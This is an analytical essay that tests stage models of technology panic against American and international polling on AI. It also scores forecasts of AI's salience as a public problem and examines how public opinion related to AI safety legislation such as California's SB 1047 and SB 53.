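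Gallup did not find the same calming in middle age. It reported that negative perceptions grew in every age group in 2026. With two pollsters and several age groups, someone can usually find one line that rises, peaks and falls. The 50-to-64s would be good evidence for the cycle if a supporter had singled out that age group in 2023.

Young people's worries about jobs may explain part of their shift against AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 62 to 75 percent in a single year in Gallup's. The share who told Gallup they had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29 percent in 2025 to 41 percent in 2026. But young people had soured on AI in general, so their pessimism about jobs may be a result of that shift as well as a cause.

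### Scoring the 2026 readings

Three forecasts for 2026 show how a score would work. The first repeats the 2025 reading. The second takes the average of all earlier readings. The third extends a straight line through the readings since 2023, on the assumption that fear is fading.

| Forecast for 2026 | Gallup prediction | Miss | Pew prediction | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as 2025 (persistence) | 31% | 8 | 50% | 2 |
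| Average of earlier readings | 34% | 5 | 45.6% | 6.4 |
| Fear keeps fading | 25% | 14 | 49% | 3 |
| Actual reading | 39% | | 52% | |

On Gallup's question, the average has a skill score of 1 − 5/8, or about 0.4, against persistence. The fading forecast scores 1 − 14/8, or −0.75. Any model that predicted a further decline, however small, would have missed by more than 8 points and scored below zero.

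On Pew's question, persistence beats the other two forecasts. The average scores −2.2, because it includes the low readings from before 2023, and the fading forecast scores −0.5. The average lost badly here although it won in the other series, in the same country and within about two months.

A single reading is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. If two methods were equally good, each would win any one comparison about half the time, and a given method would win five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. With a yearly survey starting in 2026, five comparisons would take until 2030.

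The starting date also matters. Grady and Castro gave no rate of decline, but suppose someone had used their panic cycle model in May 2023 to predict that Gallup's 40 percent would fall by five points a year. The predictions of 35, 30 and 25 percent would have missed by 4, 1 and 14 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 9, 9 and 1. The model's skill score would have been 0.7 after two years and zero after three, when both forecasts would have missed by a total of 19 points.

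Three years is a short time for a model whose historical examples take decades. But a legislator who predicted in 2023 that the public would be about as worried in 2026 would have been off by one point on Gallup's question and correct on Pew's.

### More use and more worry

In the tech panic cycle, fear fades because people become familiar with a technology, so the growing use of AI should have reassured people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 percent. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

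Some of that increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. But the share expecting more harm also rose among people who gave an opinion, from 54 to 62 percent.

Concern about AI didn't fall as self-reported knowledge rose, either. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI grew from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, while the share who see it doing more harm than good grew by eight points. In Quinnipiac's surveys, self-rated knowledge hardly changed.

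Within a single survey, the link between knowledge and worry depends on the question. Gallup found in 2024 that people who knew more about AI were generally less concerned. But in the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. The same poll found that 44 percent of the first group were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 12 percent of the second. Knowing more about AI seems to go with both stronger concern and stronger excitement.

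The other prediction that follows from familiarity is that users should be less afraid than non-users, and the polls support it well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62 percent of Americans who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47 percent of all Americans.

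These gaps can't show that use reduces worry, because people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its late-winter and summer 2026 surveys. Between the two, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share of these non-users expecting a negative impact rose from 46 to 54 percent. That could mean some people who disliked AI stopped using it, though there were only 195 non-users in the first survey and 253 in the second.

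Even if using AI reassures people, the effect on national opinion would be small. In the summer survey, 21 percent of Americans had not used AI in the past month. If half of them became light users and adopted light users' views, the share of Americans expecting a negative impact would fall by about one and a half percentage points. New worry among people who already use AI could easily outweigh that.

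People also judge AI's effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on society, as they do with the internet. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that 50 percent of Americans called AI good for them personally, while 42 percent called it good for society.

### The parties change places

Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the parties were nearly level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

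The gap between the parties moved by about 22 points in three years, while Pew's national figure was 52 percent at both the start and the end. Since the two parties are of similar size, Republicans must have become less concerned by roughly as much as Democrats became more concerned. The panic cycle, applied to each party separately, would place Republicans in Deflating Fears and Democrats in Rising Panic, even though both have had the same technology for the same length of time.

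Other 2026 surveys also found Democrats more negative, though the size of the gap varied a lot. Labow (2026) summarised one of these surveys, an AP-NORC poll, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Source | View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 38% | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 71% | 77% | 68% |
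| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative impact on the U.S. | 39% | 41% | 36% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| ABC News (Ipsos), October | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |

YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question four months apart, and the party gap was 9 points in YouGov's poll and 22 in AP-NORC's. The parties may have moved further apart over the summer, or the difference may come from method, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability sample. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a wide gap, from a September poll in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

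Party cues are a plausible cause of the parties swapping places. A Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House in January 2025, between Pew's surveys, and by October 2026 President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". But nobody seems to have used party cues to publish a dated forecast of the swap, so this explanation benefits from hindsight, as stage models do when people use them to explain old trends.

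The swap may not last, because opinions that have not settled along party lines can still move if a party's leaders change their position. Labow reported that 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent preferred the Republicans.

Quinnipiac and ABC News also asked about human extinction, a fear that Weiss-Blatt thought had faded. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. ABC News found that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. That number is lower because seeing a high risk is a much stronger claim than being somewhat concerned. Neither result has a 2023 or 2024 reading to compare it with, so we can't tell whether this fear fell and came back. But many Americans still had it two years after Weiss-Blatt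 described its decline in politics and the press.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was around half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but 16 percent in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). People who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country, and in 15 of the 25 the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

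If every country follows the same curve, South Korea must be near either the start or the end of it. One survey isn't enough to determine which, because the panic cycle predicts low fear in both places. Concern should soon rise sharply if South Koreans haven't yet panicked, but stay low if they have already got used to AI.

Age patterns also differ between countries. In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18 percent of those aged 18 to 34. Older people were more concerned in most of the countries surveyed, as they were in the United States until young Americans caught up. A four-stage model gives no basis for predicting whether young Greeks will become more concerned too.

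Pew repeated its polling in 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported that awareness of AI was growing, and that concern was growing in some places. People in high-income countries were especially worried. Concern is therefore rising outside the United States too, but not in every country at once.

### What defenders can reply

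By 2026, worry in Gallup's series had regained eight of the nine points it had lost, and among adults under 30 it was 17 points above its 2023 level. Supporters of the tech panic cycle could call this rise a "micropanic," since Grady and Castro wrote that scandals and new features would cause these while fear was deflating. But among adults under 30, the micropanic would then be larger than the original panic. If a rise of that size can count as a micropanic, it is hard to think of one too large to count.

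A fixed definition of a micropanic would make the model falsifiable again. A supporter could say, for example, that a micropanic reverses no more than half of the previous decline and ends by the next yearly survey. Gallup's 2026 result already breaks the first condition. A minimum size would also help, because Pew's results have changed so little since 2023 that their ups and downs are mostly noise.

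Alternatively, the peak may have come later than Grady and Castro thought, in 2026 or at some point still ahead. This is reasonable, since they never gave a date. But then the claim that panic was nearing its height in 2023 was wrong by at least three years, and the decline Gallup measured between 2023 and 2025 was a lull in the middle of Rising Panic, which the model doesn't allow for. Their advice to hold off on new laws could have sounded in 2023 like a wait of a year or two, but if the peak can move whenever worry rises, the wait has no definite end.

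Worries about AI and jobs have grown. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 56 to 70 percent in under a year in Quinnipiac's. Some defenders of stage models might say that the 2023 fear of chatbots, fake pictures and cheating students faded, and that a new fear about jobs and machines that escape control replaced it. But Grady and Castro had already listed job loss and human extinction among the fears of 2023, and starting a new cycle for each fear would also be retrofitting.

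The strongest part of the defence is that the polling series are short. Four Gallup readings can't refute a model whose examples lasted from about forty years to more than four centuries, and Pew's 50-to-64-year-olds have behaved as the model predicts for three years. If Pew keeps asking the same question, supporters could test the model by predicting now that concern in this age group will stay below 50 percent, and that concern among adults under 30 will be lower in 2029 than in 2026, when it was 55 percent.

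## How well forecasters have predicted AI's place in public opinion

Users of stage models have rarely put numbers and dates on their predictions about AI, but people on forecasting sites have. The sites' forecasts are a useful comparison because forecasters can use past data, the news and any stage model they find convincing. They also show whether anyone can beat a persistence forecast on these questions.

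### The 2025 question about the country's top problem

Every month Gallup asks about a thousand Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words and can name several problems. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, including "advancement of computers/technology". It has no separate category for AI, so this category is its closest measure of AI's salience.

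AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, asked people to forecast that category in a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part and that their median forecast was for the share to more than quadruple, to 2 percent, by the end of 2025. In April 2025, about 2 percent of Gallup's respondents named crime and 2 percent education, so the forecasters expected technology to become roughly as prominent as those issues.

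The outcome was 0.625 percent, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The 317 people who answered the question therefore had a median error of about 1.4 percentage points. Repeating the average for the last four months of 2024, 0.38 percent, would have given an error of about 0.25 points. Against that persistence forecast, the forecasters' skill score is 1 − 1.375/0.245, or about −4.6.

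The exact score means little, because Gallup rounds to whole numbers and reports the smallest shares only as "less than 0.5%". The 0.625 figure is the average of one month at 1 percent and three small readings counted as 0.5 each. Counting the small readings as 0.25 would change the persistence error a lot, but the forecasters would still have missed by more than a point.

Most of these forecasters had worked on AI or studied it, and their median forecasts were close to the results on several tests of AI's abilities. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The industry grew much faster than they expected, while public attention to AI grew more slowly than they expected. Someone who forecast public attention from the technology's success would also have overestimated it.

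Enthusiasm about AI doesn't fully explain the error. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which may have led them to assume that the public would soon notice. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's own staff did particularly well on this question because they expected a slower rise, although they had overestimated progress on some technical tests.

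Some participants also gave a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. Of 111 valid ranges, 73 percent contained it, so these participants were only a little overconfident. On revenue, 58 percent of the ranges contained the answer.

Two forecasting sites copied the question. Metaculus, which combines estimates submitted by its users, had a latest estimate of 1.15 percent for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. That was closer than 2 percent but still nearly double the outcome. On Manifold, where people trade on outcomes, mostly with play money, *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* gave an 18 percent chance in December 2024 that the share would exceed 5 percent. Only three people had traded by then, so the odds are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

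### Why a low reading is easy to predict until it jumps

The technology share has stayed very low since. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) for October 2025 to April 2026 with figures from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which continues to September 2026. It also includes an answer whose share followed a very different pattern.

| Month | Advancement of computers/technology | War in the Middle East |
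|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| November 2025 | under 0.5% | 1% |
| December 2025 | 1% | under 0.5% |
| January 2026 | under 0.5% | 1% |
| February 2026 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| March 2026 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| April 2026 | 1% | 8% |
| May 2026 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| June 2026 | under 0.5% | 4% |
| July 2026 | under 0.5% | 3% |
| August 2026 | 1% | 5% |
| September 2026 | 1% | 7% |

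Anyone who had predicted "1 percent or less" for technology every month would have been right all year. The small changes may not reflect any change in opinion. Gallup interviewed 1,001 people in April, so 1 percent was about ten people and anything under 0.5 percent was five or fewer. The readings of 1 percent in August and September could be the start of a rise or just chance.

The war answer was just as easy to predict until February. The United States and Israel launched military strikes on Iran on 28 February, after Gallup had finished that month's interviews, according to FOX 13's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. A persistence forecast made in February would have missed by about five points in March and about eight in April. There was no sign of the jump in the earlier readings, and a forecaster could have anticipated it only by following the conflict.

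Jumps of this size are rare. In October 2025, Gallup's table had 34 named problems at 1 percent or less, including technology. By September 2026, war in the Middle East, war in general and fuel prices had each reached 4 percent or more in at least one month, and a single conflict could explain all three. The other 31 never rose above 3 percent.

Over longer periods, though, a forecast that opinion will stay the same can be badly wrong. The share of Americans naming any economic problem rose from 16 percent in December 2006 to 86 percent in February 2009, after the financial crisis, so such a forecast would have been off by 70 points.

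A forecast submitted as a single number can hide the chance of a jump. Suppose a forecaster thinks the technology share has an 80 percent chance of staying at 0.5 percent and a 20 percent chance of being pushed to 8 percent by some event. The average of those outcomes is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8, or 2 percent, a reading the forecaster doesn't expect.

The issue-attention cycle, which predicts a decline after a jump, could have beaten persistence on the war answer. Repeating April's 8 percent would have been off by a total of 16 points over the next five months. Forecasting that attention would halve and stay at 4 percent would have been off by 6 points, for a skill score of about 0.6. But the 4 percent figure relies on hindsight, and by September the answer was back up to 7 percent, closer to the persistence forecast.

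### Two questions about sentiment

Manifold traders also bet on whether Americans would feel more positive about AI. The market *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* was on whether the share who think AI does more good than harm would reach at least 13 percent, up from 12 percent in 2025. In December 2025 the market put the chance at 33 percent, with only 12 traders. The share who think AI does more good than harm then fell to 9 percent in Gallup's survey.

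A persistence forecast of 12 percent would have given the correct answer, no. The market also leaned towards no. It gave yes a 33 percent chance, which isn't much evidence of bad judgement, because events with that probability usually don't happen. The previous year's version of the question stood at 59 percent on Manifold in December 2024, after the share had risen from 10 to 13 percent, but the share then fell to 12. Traders may have expected the improvement to continue, as a believer in the tech panic cycle would have.

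Other odds on the site show how unreliable thinly traded markets can be. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave Gallup's technology share a 12 percent chance of reaching 2 percent before the end of the year and an 11 percent chance of reaching 5 percent. Reaching 5 percent is far less likely, so a market with many active traders would probably have set those odds further apart. Manifold traders also gave the share a 22 percent chance of reaching 1 percent, which is what Gallup found that month.

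AI Digest's survey for 2026 included a question on net sentiment, the share of Americans who think AI's benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the reverse. In August 2025, YouGov put these shares at 25 and 36 percent, a net score of −11. Forecasters predict the score in YouGov's last comparable poll of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* copies the question and had 63 traders in April 2026.

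| Net sentiment in the last YouGov poll of 2026 | Chance, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Below −30 | 11% |
| −30 to −20 | 23% |
| −20 to −10 | 27% |
| −10 to 0 | 25% |
| 0 to +10 | 8% |
| +10 or higher | 7% |

The middle of this distribution is about −14, so the traders' best single guess was close to a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. The main difference was that the traders allowed for a large change, giving a one-in-three chance that the score would fall below −20.

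Newer data suggest that this risk was real. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 26 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive, almost the same as the share in August. YouGov's March survey found that 47 percent expected mostly or entirely negative effects. If the positive share was still 26 percent in March, net sentiment was about −21. But the questions differ, and the March wording may have drawn more negative answers.

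The rules for resolving the forecast only partly solve this problem. According to Manifold, a poll question about benefits and drawbacks or about positive and negative effects would count, and Eli Lifland, who decides the outcome, might also accept another wording he judges comparable. If no comparable poll appears in the second half of 2026, the forecast question will have no answer.

### Forecasts for 2028, and for when concern goes mainstream

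Some forecasters expect a jump in AI's salience by January 2028. In June 2025, Metaculus opened *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question about Gallup's January 2028 poll. On 3 October 2025, the estimate from 136 forecasters was 19.3 percent. In Gallup's October poll, only the government and poor leadership ranked higher than that, at 28 percent.

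By 3 July 2026 the estimate had dropped to 11.7 percent, based on 96 forecasters. The number of forecasters had also fallen, so some of the drop may come from a change in who took part. Even 11.7 percent would make technology about as prominent as immigration, which was at 12 percent in July. A forecast that assumed no change from July's level would be under 0.5 percent. None of the 34 small problems in Gallup's October 2025 table reached 11.7 percent in the following eleven months, although the forecasts covered a longer period.

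The two forecasts are far enough apart that the January 2028 reading should show which was closer. Persistence will have been closer if the reading is below 6 percent, and the forecasters' July estimate will have been if it is above 7 percent. Until then, the forecasters' record on the 2025 question is a reason to doubt them, but it is only one question, and a jump is more likely over two and a half years than over one.

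Forecasts for another Metaculus question, *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States* (2023), have to be read with its resolution rule, because the title fits more than one definition of "mainstream." In February 2025, the median date from 72 forecasters was March 2026, with a 25 percent chance of a date before May 2025 and a 25 percent chance of one after September 2027. If "mainstream" meant that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, Pew's series had reached that level in 2023. If it meant that many Americans named AI as a top national problem, it had not happened by September 2026, when 1 percent named technology in Gallup's poll.

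| Question | Forecast | Persistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming technology as a top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Gallup's "more good than harm" at 13% or higher in 2026 | 33% chance | 12%, so no | 9%, so no |
| YouGov's net sentiment, last poll of 2026 | About −14 | −11 | Open |
| Share naming technology as a top problem, January 2028 | 11.7% | Under 0.5% | Open |

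### The reasons forecasters gave

None of the reasons that Epoch AI reported for the salience forecasts involved stages. Some people who predicted more than 5 percent thought that job losses and concern about AI safety would make public attention spike. Their reasoning resembles the theory that events move opinion, and they were wrong mainly about when these causes would take effect. Epoch AI suspected that many others had picked a small round number such as 1 or 2 percent.

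The leading arguments on the Metaculus page for January 2028 were that the public was focused on the economy, immigration and government, that technology had stayed under 0.5 percent for years, and that even major issues got modest shares. None of these arguments involved stages either. All three supported a low number, and the second is close to a persistence forecast.

Forecasters may have used stage models without saying so, since most never explain the numbers they submit. But the models don't specify when opinion will change or by how much, so they would have been little help in choosing a number. Anyone who thinks the stages do imply a number for January 2028 can still submit it until the first day of that month.

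## Whether opinion trends show which AI safety measures can pass

Predicting a poll helps a legislator only if public opinion affects which laws can pass. Each view of how opinion moves implies advice on when to legislate, and by late 2026 American politicians and voters had decided enough AI measures to compare that advice with the results.

### When each view says to act

Based on the tech panic cycle, ITIF advised policymakers in 2023 to "hit pause" on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle's final stage, when people ridicule the old fears and "cooler heads" lead the discussion. Downs's issue-attention cycle implies nearly the opposite, that supporters of a law should pass it while public attention is near its peak.

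In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) applies the crash-and-recovery view to AI. He expects that if AI investment collapses, Congress will rush to respond and shelve the broader reforms that take time to write, so he wants lawmakers to start debating those reforms now. A crash could stay within the technology industry, as in 2000, or spread through the whole economy, as in 2008. He takes the second possibility seriously because AI companies have borrowed in ways outsiders can't easily see and own stakes in one another.

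His proposals include turning abandoned data centres into a public computing service, separating ownership of AI models from ownership of data centres, expanding unemployment insurance and creating an agency to regulate AI and digital markets. Most deal with finance, jobs and market power. The agency comes closest to a safety measure, so a legislator worried about dangerous AI systems would also need to prepare other bills.

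People who think events move opinion would also draft bills now, as Ramzanali advises, but they wouldn't assume that the event will be a crash. A cyberattack might create support for security rules but none for unemployment insurance. Downs's model gives no reason to wait either, and only ITIF recommends delay.

### How closely law follows opinion

Advice about timing matters only if public opinion influences law. Rasmussen, Romeijn and Toshkov (2018) tested for this influence in *Dynamics of Regulatory Policymaking in Sweden*, using four proposals that Swedish pollsters had asked about in the same words for at least ten years: phasing out nuclear energy, introducing a six-hour working day, selling alcohol in supermarkets and lowering alcohol taxes. They compared public support with the number of parliamentary documents on each subject and with what the government did, over periods of 10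 to 16 years. They also searched 2,219 newspaper articles and coded 401 statements by companies, unions, experts and other groups.

Public support did seem to make politicians discuss proposals more. For proposals that would have changed existing policy, going from the lowest to the highest support in the data more than doubled the predicted number of documents on them a year later. But the government did what a survey question proposed only once, in 2004, when it decided to close the second reactor at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. By then, the public and most of the groups quoted in newspapers had turned against the phase-out. The six-hour day never became law, though it had more supporters than opponents in every year but one.

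Swedish nuclear policy went against the majority more than once. While closing Barsebäck, the government let companies renovate and expand other reactors, which largely made up for the lost capacity. In 2010, a new government abolished the phase-out even though a majority supported it. Support for a phase-out grew after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the only response was more discussion in parliament. Alcohol policy mostly followed public opinion. Support for lower alcohol taxes fell, and the government raised them in 2013 and 2014.

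Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that strong public dislike of a policy might lead politicians to change it, but that strong support for a policy doesn't necessarily lead them to adopt it. Their study covered only four issues in one country, too few to settle the matter, and they note that policy changes are rare. Someone who predicted every year that the government would not adopt the polled proposal would have been wrong about once in fifty attempts. Such a persistence forecast is as hard to beat for laws as it is for opinion.

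Soroka and Wlezien found a closer link between opinion and policy in their studies of government spending. One reason may be that a government can raise a budget by 2 percent when opinion shifts a little, while a ban either passes or fails. But according to Rasmussen and colleagues, Lax and Phillips found in 2012 that particular policies in American states matched the majority's view about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

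Public opinion doesn't explain well why American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors. They placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island and eight years before polls showed a majority against new plants. Local opposition and protests may have raised costs, but slower growth in electricity demand and expensive construction also gave utilities reasons to stop. Hostile opinion may then have helped keep orders from returning, but few came back when opinion improved. Support for nuclear energy reached 62 percent in 2010, and over the next decade companies started building only four large reactors and abandoned two of them.

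Public hostility had a clearer effect on genetically modified crops in Europe. The European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 several governments, including those of France, Denmark and Greece, said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified food. A minority of countries could do this because approval needed far more than half of the votes. Approvals resumed after the new rules took effect in 2004. Opponents of modified food still outnumbered supporters by three to one in 2010, so a government that had waited for the public to calm down before legislating would have waited at least six years longer.

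### A veto and a signature in the same mood

California's SB 1047 was the first major test of public support for an AI safety law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify that they had complied. It would also have created a state board and let the attorney general sue. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

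Polls found more support than opposition for the bill, but the size of the lead depended on the question. In July, AIPI (2024), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 47 percent of Californians wanted their legislators to vote for it, 15 percent wanted them to vote against it and 38 percent weren't sure. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a second survey of 1,018 likely voters two weeks before the veto. AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and included arguments from both sides. In that survey, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

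Among respondents with an opinion, support was 76 percent in the first poll and 71 percent in the second. The bill probably hadn't become more popular. Many people had no opinion until a pollster described it to them. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports another poll, but the organisation co-sponsored the bill, and the poll surveyed voters nationwide about a California bill.

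The joint poll is the best of the three because a critic helped write it, but even there the supporters' lead shrank, to 48 percent against 33 percent, when people heard that supporters included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk and that critics included Nancy Pelosi and many start-ups. Voters would hear those names in a real campaign, so a governor might reasonably have taken the smaller lead more seriously.

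Newsom (2024) didn't mention polls in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be as dangerous. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had strongly resisted the bill. In a California State Senate press release, Teri Olle, whose organisation had backed the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much his stated reasons and the lobbying each contributed to the decision.

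Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a different AI safety law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It left out the audits and new state board that SB 1047 would have required. Pew's and Gallup's surveys both showed little change in national opinion between the veto and the signing.

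The content of the bill changed much more than public opinion did. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out three months before he signed SB 53 and described public opinion on AI's effects as divided. That is compatible with the polls on SB 1047, because people who disagree about whether AI will do good can still agree that its developers should follow safety rules.

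New York followed in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement had failed in California within the previous two years.

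### Ninety-nine votes to one

The states could pass these laws partly because Congress had not stopped them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, despite heavy lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers had also supported it.

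The vote is weak evidence of demand for AI safety laws, though. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued the rules their own states already had and feared losing popular grants for internet access. The Markup (2025) reported that opponents also argued the moratorium would spread deepfakes (realistic fake videos), endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. People can support laws on these familiar consumer problems without believing that AI could escape human control.

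State officials were also a powerful lobby. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. It described a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, accepted this deal before it collapsed on the final night of voting. The final 99 to 1 vote therefore exaggerates how firmly senators opposed a moratorium.

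The idea of overriding state AI laws soon returned. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a House bill that would do so for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) explained that the draft combined the override with a federal approach to governing AI. By the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

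Voters' views on who should regulate AI would not have helped a forecaster much, because each side of the fight over state laws can cite a poll in its favor. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of early 2026, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to and 33 percent weren't sure. In AIPI's joint poll of Californians, 47 percent wanted their state to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

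### Human control and the superintelligence ban

Americans support keeping AI under control by a much larger margin than they support any particular bill. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC pollsters in September 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right pace, and 8 percent too slowly. Labow noted that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized human control.

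In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would go much further than any state law. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not passed by early December, and it will expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

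The 80 percent figure for people who want human control doesn't measure support for this bill. About half of respondents in the same poll thought it was highly important for the government to promote innovation, which a pause would restrict. Someone can also want AI under human control and think testing or audits would achieve it. To measure support for the ban, a pollster would have to describe its penalties and the objections to it, as the joint poll on SB 1047 did.

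Low salience is another obstacle. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The title is too harsh, since a person can care about AI and still put the cost of living first. But a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI in their top two, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and did rank AI there. That is about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share of all voters who ranked AI that high. A politician who ignores the fear of extinction therefore risks losing few votes.

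Neither party gains much by taking up AI. Two in five Americans trusted neither party to handle it. Although 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it, he could still resist new laws. ABC News reported that he met technology executives at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

Industry support didn't remove the obstacle either. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more government oversight, which Cappelletti said put Trump at odds with them. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban itself. In 2024 a governor had sided with AI companies that didn't want a law, but in 2026 a president rejected requests for one from some of the same companies. A forecast based only on what the industry wanted would have predicted the veto, but not the Senate vote or the stalemate in Washington.

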